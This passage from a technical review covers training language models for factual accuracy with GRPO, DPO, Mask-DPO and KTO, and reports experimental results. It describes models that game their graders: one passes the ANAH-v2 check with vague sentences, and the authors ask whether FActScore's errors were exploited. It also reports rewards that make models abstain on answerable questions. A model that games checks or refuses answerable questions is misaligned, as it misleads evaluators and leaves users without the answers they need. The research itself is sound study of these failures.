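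GRPO approaches the 50% threshold by comparing responses within each group. If an abstention earns 0, it becomes more likely when the group has more wrong answers than right ones, because the average reward is then negative. This can happen even when the group includes a correct answer. With one correct answer, six wrong ones and one abstention, the average is −0.625, so the abstention becomes more likely. *TruthRL* is therefore mistaken in describing every group with both an abstention and a correct answer as one that penalises abstention.

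The reward also depends on the grader. When a simple rule replaced the language model that graded the answers, the trained model abstained on about 96% of CRAG questions and got essentially none right, probably because the rule rejected many correct answers. If a model is right 80% of the time but the grader accepts only half of its correct answers, its apparent success rate is 40%, which is below the threshold. Training then teaches the model to abstain on questions it can answer.

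*TruthRL* also compared GRPO with DPO. DPO left the share of wrong answers on CRAG at 43.7%, about the same as before training. Collecting new pairs after each round of DPO reduced it to 29.5% by the third round, but it rose to 33.9% in the fourth. GRPO reduced the share to 19.4%. This suggests that fresh samples help, though the result for DPO also depends on how the pairs were built.

### Rewarding abstention only when every sample fails

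A fixed reward for abstaining can make a model stop answering before it has learned what it could get right. Gao and colleagues call this the "abstention trap". Early in training, many groups of samples contain only wrong answers and abstentions, and training on those groups makes abstaining more likely. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with TruthRL's reward on Natural Questions, using 64 questions per batch, the model rapidly reached 100% abstention. Every sample then earned the same reward, so learning stopped.

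One remedy is to reward abstention only on questions the model doesn't know. *TruthRL* tried this by sampling 256 answers to each question before training and labeling the question unknown if all of them were wrong. Adding this to the three-way reward increased the share of wrong answers on CRAG from 19.4% to 21.9%. *TruthRL* attributes the increase to the labels becoming outdated as the model changes.

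KARL updates the labels continuously by using the samples that GRPO draws anyway:

- If at least one answer in the group is correct, correct answers earn 1 point, and both wrong answers and abstentions lose 1.
- If none is correct, abstentions earn 1 point and wrong answers lose 1.

The answering threshold now depends on the other samples. Suppose a group has eight samples, and each answer has a chance $p$ of being right. If the other seven samples are all answers, an abstention earns a point only when all seven are wrong, which has probability $(1-p)^7$. Answering is then better when $p>(1-p)^7$, which means $p$ above about 20%. This threshold is much lower than TruthRL's 50%, but it rises as more of the other samples abstain, because fewer are left that could be correct.

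Gao and colleagues divide training into two stages. In the first, half of the questions use the rule above, and the other half use a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. On that second half, wrong answers and abstentions earn the same reward, so a group containing only those can't push the model towards abstaining. The second stage uses the rule above for every question.

Training used 19,200 examples from Natural Questions and none from TriviaQA. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as percentages of all questions.

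| Training | Natural Questions: correct | Wrong | Abstained | TriviaQA: correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 | 55.3 | 6.0 | 71.6 | 27.1 | 1.3 |
| 1 for correct, 0 otherwise | 56.3 | 43.7 | 0.0 | 76.8 | 23.2 | 0.0 |
| TruthRL's reward | 34.9 | 11.5 | 53.6 | 61.4 | 6.3 | 32.3 |
| KARL | 42.7 | 16.7 | 40.6 | 67.9 | 8.6 | 23.5 |

KARL kept more correct answers than TruthRL's reward but also made more mistakes. On Natural Questions, it answered 13 percentage points more of the questions, and correct answers made up 60% of the increase. If a correct answer earns one point and a mistake loses one, the extra answers raise the score. With Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, KARL answered 33.5 percentage points more than TruthRL's reward, but correct answers made up only 43% of the increase, so its score was lower. Gao and colleagues use a different score that gives more credit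 for answering, and KARL scores higher on it with both models.

Rewarding only correct answers raised accuracy on Natural Questions by almost 18 points. GRPO never trains the model to imitate the reference answer, so this gain probably came from answers the model already gave some of the time. KARL's first stage keeps part of this benefit. After that stage, the model was correct on 50.6% of the questions and wrong on 31.4%. The second stage lowered the share of wrong answers by almost 15 points, but it also lowered the share of correct answers by about 8 points.

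The mixture in the first stage matters. When Gao and colleagues used the simple reward for every question in that stage, the model stopped abstaining. It never started again in the second stage, because its samples contained no abstentions to reward. When they used only KARL's rule from the start, the model abstained on half of the questions and got 36.0% right, almost the same as with TruthRL's reward. KARL's lower threshold therefore did little by itself, and the early phase of training seems to have mattered more.

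### Why training may not settle at the threshold

The answering threshold describes the best policy for a given reward, whereas training changes the policy gradually and changes the model's success rate along the way. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, study how this affects the result. Their general setting has one option that pays $b$ points for certain and another that pays $r$ points if it succeeds, which happens with probability $p$. The risky option pays more on average when

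$$\frac{pr}{b}>1$$

Abstention fits this description. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer earns $-\lambda$. Adding $\lambda$ to every reward makes abstaining worth $\lambda$ for certain, a correct answer worth $1+\lambda$ and a wrong answer worth 0. The condition becomes $p>\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, which is the same as the answering threshold. Here, however, $p$ is the model's average success rate over many questions, measured before training.

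Bottman and Oblomkov tested the prediction with Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct on GSM8K's school maths problems. The model got 70.1% of its answers right before training, so it should have kept answering at penalties below 2.34 and stopped at higher ones. They trained it for 100 steps at four penalties, with two runs at the lowest and two at the highest.

| Penalty for a mistake | Success rate needed | Problems on which the model abstained after training |
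|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 37% | 1% and 3% |
| 1.88 | 65% | 3% |
| 2.93 | 75% | 6% |
| 9.38 | 90% | 99% or more in both runs |

The run with a penalty of 2.93 is the exception. At the start, abstaining earned a higher average reward than answering, yet the trained model answered 94% of the problems. Its success rate on the problems it answered rose past 75% within 40 steps, and from then on answering earned the higher average reward.

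The runs with the lowest penalty suggest that this rise came from the model getting better at the problems, not from abstaining on the hardest ones. The model hardly abstained at all in those runs, and its success rates still rose from 71% and 73% to 79%.

Bottman and Oblomkov call this a race. While abstaining earns more reward than answering, each update makes answers rarer, but practice also makes the remaining answers more accurate. Answering recovers only if accuracy passes the threshold before the answers disappear, since the model then has none left to improve. At a penalty of 9.38, accuracy reached 80% in one run and 77% in the other, well short of the 90% needed, and the answers disappeared between steps 40 and 80.

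This explains how two reward schemes that give the same average reward at the start can lead to different results. Bottman and Oblomkov compared a scheme that checks each attempt with a "lottery" that rewards attempts at random, at the model's initial success rate. The lottery rewards good and bad attempts equally often, so it doesn't encourage improvement. They used logic puzzles in which the model could get a guaranteed reward by claiming without proof that a statement follows from a set of rules, or take a risk by trying to show that it doesn't. In four pairs of runs with $pr/b=0.95$, every model trained with the checker ended up giving the honest verdict on 68% to 85% of the puzzles where the claim was false, while every model trained with the lottery did so on at most 1%.

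They didn't run the lottery for abstention, so its role there is inferred from the puzzles. Factual questions may also leave less room for improvement than arithmetic, because practice can make a model more careful with sums but can't supply a birthday it never learned. The large accuracy gain on Natural Questions shows that a model's success rate on facts can still rise during training, at least where it already gives the right answer occasionally.

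The GSM8K runs also show that a model may not apply the threshold to each question separately. With the highest penalty, the model abstained even on problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training. With the two lowest penalties, it answered most of the problems where its success rate was below the threshold. Learning to abstain on one problem evidently made it more likely to abstain on others. The model was very small, but the result suggests that a penalty chosen for the hardest questions could also make a model abstain on easy ones.

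Dividing advantages by the standard deviation can distort the threshold further. Suppose seven of eight samples abstain and earn 0, and the eighth gives an answer. After the division, the answer's advantage is about 2.65 if it is right and about −2.65 if it is wrong, whether the penalty is 1 or 9. So when answers are rare, training works as if the penalty were 1 and the threshold 50%. Bottman and Oblomkov cite a proof of this by Che and colleagues and left out the division in their own runs.

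They suggest starting with a lenient reward and making it stricter only once the model's measured success rate is high enough for answering to be worthwhile under the stricter one. On the logic puzzles, this kept models honest under a reward that had eliminated most of their honest answers when used from the start of training. KARL's two stages follow a similar order, but the switch happens at a fixed point in training, regardless of the success rate.

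## Direct preference optimisation on correct and incorrect answers

DPO trains on pairs of answers in which one is preferred, such as "Canberra" over "Sydney" for the capital of Australia, so the developer doesn't assign scores to mistakes or abstentions. Training raises the probability of the correct answer relative to the incorrect one. Because the loss depends only on this relative probability, it can fall even while the correct answer becomes less likely, provided the incorrect answer's probability falls by a larger factor.

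### The DPO gradient

Let $m=\beta[\rho(y_w)-\rho(y_l)]$ be the margin of a pair, which measures how far training has shifted the odds towards the chosen answer. The loss on the pair is $-\log\sigma(m)$, and its derivative with respect to $m$ is $-\sigma(-m)$. The reference model never changes, so only the policy's own log-probabilities contribute to the gradient of $m$. The chain rule then gives the gradient that Rafailov and colleagues derive:

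$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-m)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Training moves the parameters against this gradient, so each pair raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected answer. The weight $\sigma(-m)$ scales both changes. It is 0.5 at the start, when $m$ is zero, 0.88 when the pair is ranked wrongly with a margin of −2, and 0.12 when the margin is +2. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight can cause the model to degenerate.

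"Wrongly" here means relative to the reference model, so a pair starts with a weight of 0.5 whether the model prefers Sydney or already prefers Canberra. Suppose the model gives Sydney twice the probability of Canberra, and training reverses that ratio. At $\beta=0.1$, the margin is 0.14 and the weight is still 0.47, so DPO weights the pair almost as heavily as it did before the model got the answer right. The weight drops to 0.12 only after the odds of Canberra over Sydney have risen by a factor of almost 500 million.

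### Where the lost probability goes

Suppose the model answers the question about Australia's capital with "Sydney" 50% of the time, "Canberra" 25%, "Melbourne" 15% and "don't know" 10%. Each answer $v$ has a score $z_v$, and its probability $p_v$ is proportional to $e^{z_v}$. A training step of size $\eta$ that lowers the log-probability of one answer $y$ changes the scores as follows:

$$\Delta z_y=-\eta\,(1-p_y),\qquad \Delta z_v=+\eta\,p_v\quad\text{for every other answer }v$$

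The score of every other answer rises in proportion to its own current probability. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, derive the same pattern for single tokens, except that the whole update also shrinks when the rejected token is improbable.

The table shows the probabilities after one large step ($\eta=1$) that pushes down a single rejected answer but does not yet push up a chosen one. In the last column, the rejected answer is "Oslo", which the model almost never gives.

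| Answer | Before | Sydney rejected | Melbourne rejected | Oslo rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 50% | 33% | 62% | 58% |
| Canberra | 25% | 35% | 24% | 22% |
| Melbourne | 15% | 19% | 5% | 12% |
| "Don't know" | 10% | 12% | 8% | 8% |

Rejecting Sydney raises Canberra's probability most, because Canberra is the most probable of the remaining answers. Rejecting Melbourne raises Sydney's probability most, so the model becomes more confident in its main mistake. Rejecting Oslo also raises Sydney's probability and lowers that of every other answer.

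This calculation treats each answer as a single choice with an independent score. A real model generates an answer token by token, and its scores all depend on the same parameters.

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the *squeezing effect*. They proved that, for single choices, lowering the probability of one answer always raises the probability of the most likely alternative. Less likely answers tend to become even less likely, especially when the model already concentrates its probability on a few answers and the rejected one was already improbable. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), on models that process images and text, also connects the effect to "easy negatives", which are rejected answers that the model already ranks low but that DPO continues to push down.

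This is a stronger argument for self-generated negatives than the one about wasted effort. Rejecting an answer the model never gives can do harm, while rejecting its most frequent error moves probability to its next most likely answer, which helps if that answer is correct. If the second most likely answer were Melbourne, rejecting Sydney would mostly replace one false answer with another.

When a model is trained away from its wrong solutions in mathematics, its next choices seem to be right often enough for accuracy to improve. It can often reach a correct solution by several routes, whereas it can't work out a birthday it never learned. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 problems using only its wrong solutions, which were sampled afresh throughout training. Its accuracy on the MATH test set rose from 63.2% to 75.7%, compared with 76.6% for PPO and 74.1% for training on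 correct solutions only. With 256 attempts per problem, the model trained on wrong solutions solved 96.9% of the problems, the same as before training. The model trained on correct solutions solved 91.2%, so it had lost some of the alternatives it could produce before.

DPO also pushes the chosen answer up, which changes the result for single choices. The proportional terms for the two answers cancel, so one step raises the chosen score, lowers the rejected score by the same amount and leaves all other scores unchanged. In this simple setting, the chosen answer therefore always becomes more probable. For example, if Canberra's score rises by one point and Melbourne's falls by one, Canberra goes from 25% to 51% and Sydney drops to 37%.

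Ren and Sutherland acknowledge this cancellation but note that it depends on both pushes acting on the same context. In longer answers, the contexts no longer match after the first differing word. After "The capital is Sydney, which", DPO pushes down the probability of each further word in the rejected answer, and the chosen answer has no position with the same context to offset the push.

### When the chosen answer becomes less likely

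Ren and Sutherland used DPO to train language models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 general preference pairs. The log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers both fell, but those of the rejected answers fell faster. Rephrasings of both answers and the other kinds of response the researchers tracked also became less likely.

To find where the missing probability had gone, Ren and Sutherland looked at the model's most probable next token at each position in the chosen answer. The combined log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. The model had concentrated more probability on its top-ranked tokens, whether or not they formed a good answer. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this may explain why some models start repeating phrases after preference training.

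*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term *likelihood displacement* for a fall in the probability of the chosen answers during successful training. The displacement is benign if the probability moves to equally good answers, such as "yes" in place of "Yes", and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones. The paper found displacement even when training on a single prompt with one-token answers, where the chosen and rejected answers have the same context. The table gives the largest average fall in the chosen token's probability.

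| Model | Chosen over rejected | Chosen token's probability | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | "Sure" in other spellings, "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "No" with a space, "Yes" |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | "No" in other spellings, "Yes", "Yeah" |

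Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" made it more likely to say "Yes". This can happen because a model computes each token's score by comparing a vector for the context with a vector for the token, so changing the context vector changes the scores of many tokens at once. Suppose these vectors are single numbers, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1, and a token's score is its number times the context's number. To favour "No" over "Never", training increases the context's number. If it increases by one, the score of "Never" falls by two, the score of "No" falls by one, and the score of "Yes" rises by one. The score of "No" rises relative to "Never", which lowers the loss, but the score of "Yes" rises relative to both.

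Real vectors have thousands of dimensions, and the token vectors change during training too. Razin and colleagues analysed that more general case and found that the chosen answer tends to lose more when the model represents the two answers similarly. For long answers, they measure this with the *CHES score*:

$$\text{CHES}=\langle H^+,H^-\rangle-\lVert H^+\rVert^2$$

Here $H^+$ is the sum of the model's internal vectors at each position of the chosen answer, and $H^-$ is the same sum for the rejected answer. In tests on two general preference datasets, training on pairs with high scores made the chosen answers less likely, and training on pairs with low scores made them more likely. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other barely predicted these changes, so shared wording is not enough to make the chosen answers less likely.

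DPO can weaken the behaviour it is meant to reinforce even when both answers in each pair are sampled from the model. Razin and colleagues tried to make Llama 3 8B Instruct refuse more unsafe requests, using pairs of its own responses with refusals ranked above compliance. The model already refused most of the requests, so in over 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals, and a reward model chose the preferred one. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts had dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%.

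Factuality data can contain similar pairs. Grading errors can pair two correct answers, and a reward model may rank one "I don't know" above another. By analogy with the refusals, training on such pairs could move probability towards false answers. Razin and colleagues did not test factual questions, so it is unclear how often this happens.

### Remedies

One remedy is to remove the pairs that cause the problem. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, the refusal rate rose instead of falling. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but when they kept more, the refusal rate fell again. A developer who has paid to check every claim in thousands of biographies may not want to discard at least 85% of the pairs.

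A more common remedy adds a term that directly rewards a high probability for the chosen answer. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, used this loss for each pair:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}-\alpha\,\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

where $|y_w|$ is the length of the chosen answer and $\alpha$, which they set to 1, controls the strength of the added term. This term is the SFT loss per token, so the gap can no longer widen at the chosen answer's expense without a cost.

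Direct preference optimisation was tested on GSM8K with the 70B chat version of Llama 2. The model wrote 30 solutions to each problem, and each preference pair combined a correct solution with an incorrect one. A human-written solution was added to the correct ones in case the model produced none.

| Training | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6% |
| SFT on correct samples | 65.2% |
| DPO | 61.8% |
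| SFT on correct samples, then DPO | 60.3% |
| DPO with the likelihood term | 73.1% |
| The same, with twice as many pairs | 74.8% |
| Second round, with fresh samples | 78.0% |
| Third round | 81.1% |
| Fourth round | 81.6% |

Adding the likelihood term to DPO raised the result by 11 points on the same pairs. The log-probability of the chosen solutions fell during ordinary DPO and rose with the term. Running SFT first did not have the same effect, which suggests that the probability of the chosen answer has to be kept from falling during DPO itself.

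For short facts, the best evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who found that DPO lowered accuracy on PopQA when used alone but raised it when combined with a next-token loss. Their other measurements seem to show squeezing. They searched for each model's 50 most probable answers to every question. After DPO alone, the share of questions for which Qwen3-4B's list included the correct answer fell from 31.6% to 18.1%. When the correct answer was in the list, its average probability rose from 12% to 34%. Some of that rise may reflect which questions were left, because the correct answers that dropped out were probably the least likely ones. Adding the next-token loss raised the share of questions with a correct answer in the list to 66.4%.

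The likelihood term trains the model to imitate the chosen answer, so if that answer contains a fact the model hasn't learned, training on it brings back the problems of SFT on new facts. This risk is smaller when the chosen answer is one of the model's own samples.

Once "Sydney" has become rare, further training on a fixed dataset keeps lowering its probability and may shift that probability to whichever answer is now most likely. Sampling new answers from the trained model shows which mistakes it still makes. In Pang and colleagues' experiment, a second round added 4.9 points, while doubling the number of pairs in the first round added only 1.7. The gain shrank to half a point by the fourth round. On factual questions, the repeated rounds of DPO in *TruthRL* also helped at first, but the share of wrong answers rose again in the fourth round.

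The samples needn't come from the very latest version of the model. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) used DPO on samples from the starting model to raise the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on a mathematics test from 47.4% to 53.7%. Accuracy rose to 58.9% when they updated the sampling model every 100 training steps, and updating it at every step brought no further gain.

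Ren and Sutherland trained the model to imitate both the chosen and the rejected answers before running DPO, so that the rejected answers were no longer improbable when DPO lowered their probability. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT preferred the resulting model's responses to those from the usual procedure in 69% of comparisons, and Claude did so in 60%. Before DPO, each preferred its responses only 47% of the time. The test covered general helpfulness with a small model. For factuality, this method means deliberately teaching the model false answers first. It should be mostly unnecessary when the rejected answers are the model's own frequent errors, since those are already probable.

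*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) changes the optimiser but not the data. It attributes squeezing to updates against rejected answers growing along directions where the loss curves steeply. Sharpness-aware minimisation discourages these regions by computing each update at a nearby point where the loss is higher.

### The experiment of Tian and colleagues

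In 2023, before most of this analysis existed, Tian and colleagues ran the first experiment on using DPO to improve factuality. They chose 463 well-known people and 295 medical conditions and divided them as follows.

| | Training | Validation | Test | Answers per training prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 288 | 50 | 125 | 10 |
| Medical conditions | 150 | 45 | 100 | 6 |

Training used six questions per condition, and the test used one. Tian and colleagues scored every answer and formed every possible pair of answers to the same prompt, with the higher-scoring answer as the chosen one. They dropped pairs with tied scores. Ten biographies per prompt make 45 pairs and six answers per medical question make 15, so there were at most 12,960 pairs of biographies and 13,500 pairs of medical answers.

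Before DPO, Tian and colleagues ran SFT on all the sampled answers, including those that DPO would treat as rejected. This step, which is essentially the preparation Ren and Sutherland later proposed, may have limited the squeezing effect. Tian and colleagues describe sampling the answers from Llama 1 7B, so in the Llama 2 experiments, the rejected answers seem to have come from a closely related model rather than from Llama 2 itself.

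They compared FActScore labels with expected-confidence and maximum-confidence labels, which are both based on self-agreement. The table gives the average numbers of correct and wrong facts per answer for Llama 2 7B.

| Model | Biographies: correct | Wrong | Medical: correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 13.47 | 6.49 | 10.68 | 6.22 |
| DPO, FActScore labels | 19.32 | 2.76 | 13.29 | 2.97 |
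| DPO, maximum confidence | 11.74 | 3.51 | 12.94 | 5.26 |
| DPO, expected confidence | 12.68 | 3.69 | 12.80 | 5.19 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 21.41 | 6.30 | 9.61 | 6.69 |

With FActScore labels, wrong facts fell by 57% in biographies and 52% in medical answers. Correct facts rose in both, so the improvement did not come only from including fewer facts. With confidence labels, the biographies lost some correct facts as well as wrong ones, so part of that improvement came from leaving facts out.

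Two methods that change how a model generates text without fine-tuning it were less effective at reducing errors. Inference-time intervention, which shifts the model's internal activations, left 5.56 wrong facts per biography. DoLa, which compares the predictions of different layers, left 6.50. Adding DoLa to the model trained with FActScore labels reduced errors in medical answers from 2.97 to 2.67, but did not reduce errors in biographies.

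Llama-2-Chat, Meta's chat model, represents standard RLHF in this comparison. Its biographies contained about two more correct facts than those of the model trained with FActScore labels, but more than twice as many wrong ones. The share of facts that were wrong was 22.6% for Llama-2-Chat and 12.0% for the FActScore-trained model, a reduction of 47% (the paper's abstract gives 53%). For medical answers, the reduction was 50%. The comparison favours the factuality-trained models because they were trained on the same kinds of prompt that the test used, while Llama-2-Chat was trained to handle every kind of request.

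Training and evaluation both relied on FActScore, so the model could have learned to exploit its mistakes. To test this, Tian and colleagues had people check 25 answers from each of the Llama 1 models against Wikipedia. People rated 58% of the facts in the SFT model's biographies as correct, compared with 85% for the DPO model. For medical answers, the figure rose from 66% to 84%. FActScore gave a similar gain for biographies but a larger one for medical answers (27 points instead of 18). The sample is small, but it shows that the improvement did not come only from exploiting FActScore's mistakes.

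The trained models still made things up. Before DPO, Llama 1's biography of the film-maker Greta Gerwig said that she attended the San Francisco Art Institute. The biography from the version trained with FActScore labels left this out, but included an Oscar nomination for Best Actress for *Lady Bird*, a film she directed and did not act in. GPT-4 rated the answers of the model with FActScore labels more fluent than the SFT model's in only 33% of comparisons, but rated those of the models with confidence labels more fluent in 75% to 80%.

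The size of the gain may depend on how well the model knows the subject. In the FLAME pilot, almost the same procedure gained only 2.5 points. Tian and colleagues chose well-known people, and their SFT model scored 69% before this training, while the pretrained model in the pilot scored 39%. If a model has learned most of the facts about a person, its ten biographies probably include some accurate ones to use as preferred examples. The two studies also used different versions of the checker and different training settings, so this is only a likely explanation.

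Tian and colleagues also applied DPO to Llama-2-Chat itself. "Other domain" in the table means they trained on medical questions and tested on biographies, or the reverse.

| Llama-2-Chat with | Biographies: correct | Wrong | Medical: correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 21.41 | 6.30 | 9.61 | 6.69 |
| FActScore labels | 20.02 | 4.38 | 11.94 | 6.21 |
| FActScore labels, other domain | 21.06 | 5.45 | 11.56 | 6.66 |
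| Maximum confidence | 19.12 | 4.97 | 12.61 | 7.21 |
| Expected confidence | 18.77 | 5.13 | 11.51 | 6.40 |

The gains were much smaller for the chat model than for the model without chat training. Wrong facts fell by 30% in biographies and by only 7% in medical answers. If these runs used the same Llama 1 answers, many of the rejected answers may have been ones the chat model would hardly ever write, which is when squeezing is worst. Tian and colleagues did not test this.

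Training on medical questions removed 0.85 wrong facts per biography, a little under half the reduction from training on biographies. Training on biographies added almost two correct facts to each medical answer but left the number of wrong ones essentially unchanged. So some of the benefit carries over to new subjects, but only one of the two tests shows errors becoming rarer.

In one case, training with maximum-confidence labels increased the number of wrong facts in the chat model's medical answers from 6.69 to 7.21. The answers also gained three correct facts, so the share of correct facts rose slightly, from 61.9% to 62.7%. The training worked by that measure, but a patient reading one of these answers would see more false statements. The preference pairs ranked answers by the average confidence of their claims, so the labels didn't discourage the model from adding more claims of about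 the same quality.

Every pair in these experiments also trained the model to give a lower probability to a whole biography, including its true statements. Claim-level versions of DPO try to lower the probability of only the false statements. F-DPO, from Chaduvula and colleagues, still uses whole answers but includes factuality labels in the loss.

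## Long answers that are partly true

Suppose a model writes two biographies of Yo-Yo Ma with 20 claims each. The first has 16 true claims and 4 false ones, and the second has 10 of each, so the first becomes the chosen answer and the second the rejected one. DPO then reinforces every claim in the chosen biography and suppresses every claim in the rejected one, which is the wrong direction for 14 of the 40 claims (the 4 false ones in the first and the 10 true ones in the second).

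The cause is that the log-probability of an answer $y$ is a sum over its sentences $s_1,\dots,s_N$:

$$\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\pi_\theta(s_i\mid x,s_{<i})$$

DPO multiplies the gradient of the whole sum by a single weight, so a false sentence gets the same push as a true one in the same answer. Training over thousands of pairs can still make the model more factual, because true claims get 16 pushes up and 10 down, while false claims get 4 up and 10 down. Of these 40 pushes, 26 are in the right direction and 14 are in the wrong one, for a net of 12. Leaving out the 14 would raise the net to 26.

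### Masking sentences in DPO

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, leave out the misdirected pushes by hiding some sentences from the loss:

1. The policy, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, writes 32 answers to each question.
2. A trained annotator, ANAH-v2, labels each sentence as containing no facts, correct, contradicted or unverifiable. The first two labels count as correct and the last two as hallucinations.
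3. The answer with the highest share of correct sentences becomes the chosen one, and the answer with the lowest share becomes the rejected one.
4. A mask hides the hallucinated sentences in the chosen answer and the correct sentences in the rejected answer.
5. DPO trains on the sentences that remain.

In the DPO loss, two partial sums replace $\rho(y_w)$ and $\rho(y_l)$:

$$M_w=\sum_{s_i\text{ correct}}\rho(s_i),\qquad M_l=\sum_{s_j\text{ hallucinated}}\rho(s_j)$$

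The first sum runs over the chosen answer and the second over the rejected one. Here $\rho(s)$ is $\rho$ for a single sentence, given the prompt and all earlier sentences. If each sentence in the Yo-Yo Ma biographies contained one claim, the loss would keep the 16 true claims from the chosen biography and the 10 false ones from the rejected biography. Real sentences often mix true and false claims, so the masks solve only part of the problem. Masked sentences also stay in the context, so the model is still trained to write true sentences after false ones.

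Gu and colleagues trained on 8,046 questions about 2,682 topics. They tested on 177 questions about other topics from the same collection, also called ANAH, and on 183 biographies. The table gives average factuality scores in percent.

| Model | ANAH questions, ANAH-v2 | ANAH questions, FActScore | Biographies, FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 49.2 | 19.4 | 30.3 |
| DPO with FActScore labels | 56.8 | 22.7 | 38.0 |
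| DPO with ANAH-v2 labels | 68.4 | 23.4 | not reported |
| Mask-DPO | 77.5 | 25.6 | 39.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 53.4 | 21.9 | 40.5 |

Adding the masks to ordinary DPO raised the score by 9 points when measured with ANAH-v2. But ANAH-v2 was also used to choose the training pairs, and the gain was only 2 points when measured with FActScore, which was not. The gap is even larger for the number of errors. After Mask-DPO, there were 66% fewer hallucinated sentences by ANAH-v2's count, but only 13% fewer false claims by FActScore's. The masks probably help, but much of the gain measured with ANAH-v2 may come from the model writing sentences that pass ANAH-v2's check.

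Sentences without facts count as correct, so a model can avoid being marked wrong by being vague. When asked what a hei-tiki is, the original model described a carved greenstone pendant from New Zealand. The trained model left out the greenstone and mentioned Māori "cultural heritage" three times.

In the FLAME pilot, training a model to prefer retrieval-assisted biographies made it less factual. In another experiment, Gu and colleagues gave the model a reference document when it wrote the chosen answers, but not when it wrote the rejected ones. After training, 39.4% of its sentences were correct, down from 49.2%. The harm in the pilot could have come from penalising true claims in the rejected biographies, but the masks should have prevented that in Gu and colleagues' experiment. Unfamiliar facts or a difference in style therefore seem more likely causes.

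### Does the training carry over to new topics?

None of the test topics appeared in training, so the gains in the table are evidence that the training helps with new topics. Gu and colleagues then asked which training data help most, and found that variety of topics mattered more than several questions about the same one. With 2,682 training questions, one question on each of 2,682 topics gave a score of 69.0%, compared with 65.0% for three questions on each of 894 topics.

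Gu and colleagues also split the training topics into the half closer to the test topics and the half further away, using the model's own internal representations to measure distance. Llama scored 73.4% after training on the closer half and 68.9% after training on the further half. When they measured distance with another model's representations, the gap was less than a point, about the same as between two random halves. They suggest that each model stores topics in a kind of network, where a correction to one topic spreads to its neighbours.

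Their further claim, that training changes the model's knowledge and not just which answers it tends to give, has weaker support. They sampled up to 256 answers per question and kept the best. If training had only made good answers more frequent, they would expect the trained model's lead to disappear gradually as the number of samples grew, and they report that it did not. But the lead shrank from 23 points with one sample to 13 with 256. The score also ignores omissions, so a model that had learned to leave out doubtful details would keep some lead too.

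### KTO and labels for single sentences

Mask-DPO still needs two answers to the same question. *FactAlign* avoids this by using Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, or KTO, which learns from single answers labelled good or bad. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, named the method after two psychologists who argued that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. With equal weights for good and bad answers, the loss for one answer is

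$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}}(y)=1-\sigma(u),\qquad u=\begin{cases}\beta\,(\rho(y)-z_0)&\text{if }y\text{ is good}\\ \beta\,(z_0-\rho(y))&\text{if }y\text{ is bad}\end{cases}$$

The reference point $z_0$ is the policy's KL divergence from the reference model, which is the average of $\rho$ over the policy's own answers. KTO compares each answer with $z_0$ rather than with a rejected or chosen counterpart, as DPO does, so it doesn't need paired answers. Sampling enough answers to measure $z_0$ would be slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it by matching prompts with answers to other prompts in the same batch.

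KTO makes it much easier to train on individual sentences because it doesn't need paired examples. One biography may mention Yo-Yo Ma's birthplace in its second sentence and another in its seventh, after different text, so the two sentences don't form a natural pair. With KTO, each sentence can be a separate example, with the prompt and the earlier sentences as its context.

KTO also differs from DPO on examples that contradict what the policy has learned. Its gradient is proportional to $\sigma(u)(1-\sigma(u))$, which is 0.25 at $u=0$ but only 0.02 at $u=-4$, while the corresponding DPO weight at a margin of −4 is 0.98. KTO therefore learns little from labels that strongly contradict the policy. This is useful if the grader made a mistake, but it may also prevent KTO from learning from correct labels on hard questions.

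In a test of general helpfulness, Ethayarajh and colleagues used KTO to train Mistral 7B with only one answer per prompt, which removed 72% of the data. The model's answers beat the reference answers 63% of the time, compared with 60% for DPO trained on the full set of pairs. The margin of error was almost 4 points, so the safe conclusion is that KTO did about as well as DPO without using pairs.

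*FactAlign* applies KTO to both whole answers and individual sentences. An answer counts as good if its $F_1@100$, the combined score for precision and recall with 100 expected claims, is above 0.75. A sentence counts as good only if Wikipedia supports every claim in it. The total loss is the answer-level loss plus twice the average sentence-level loss.

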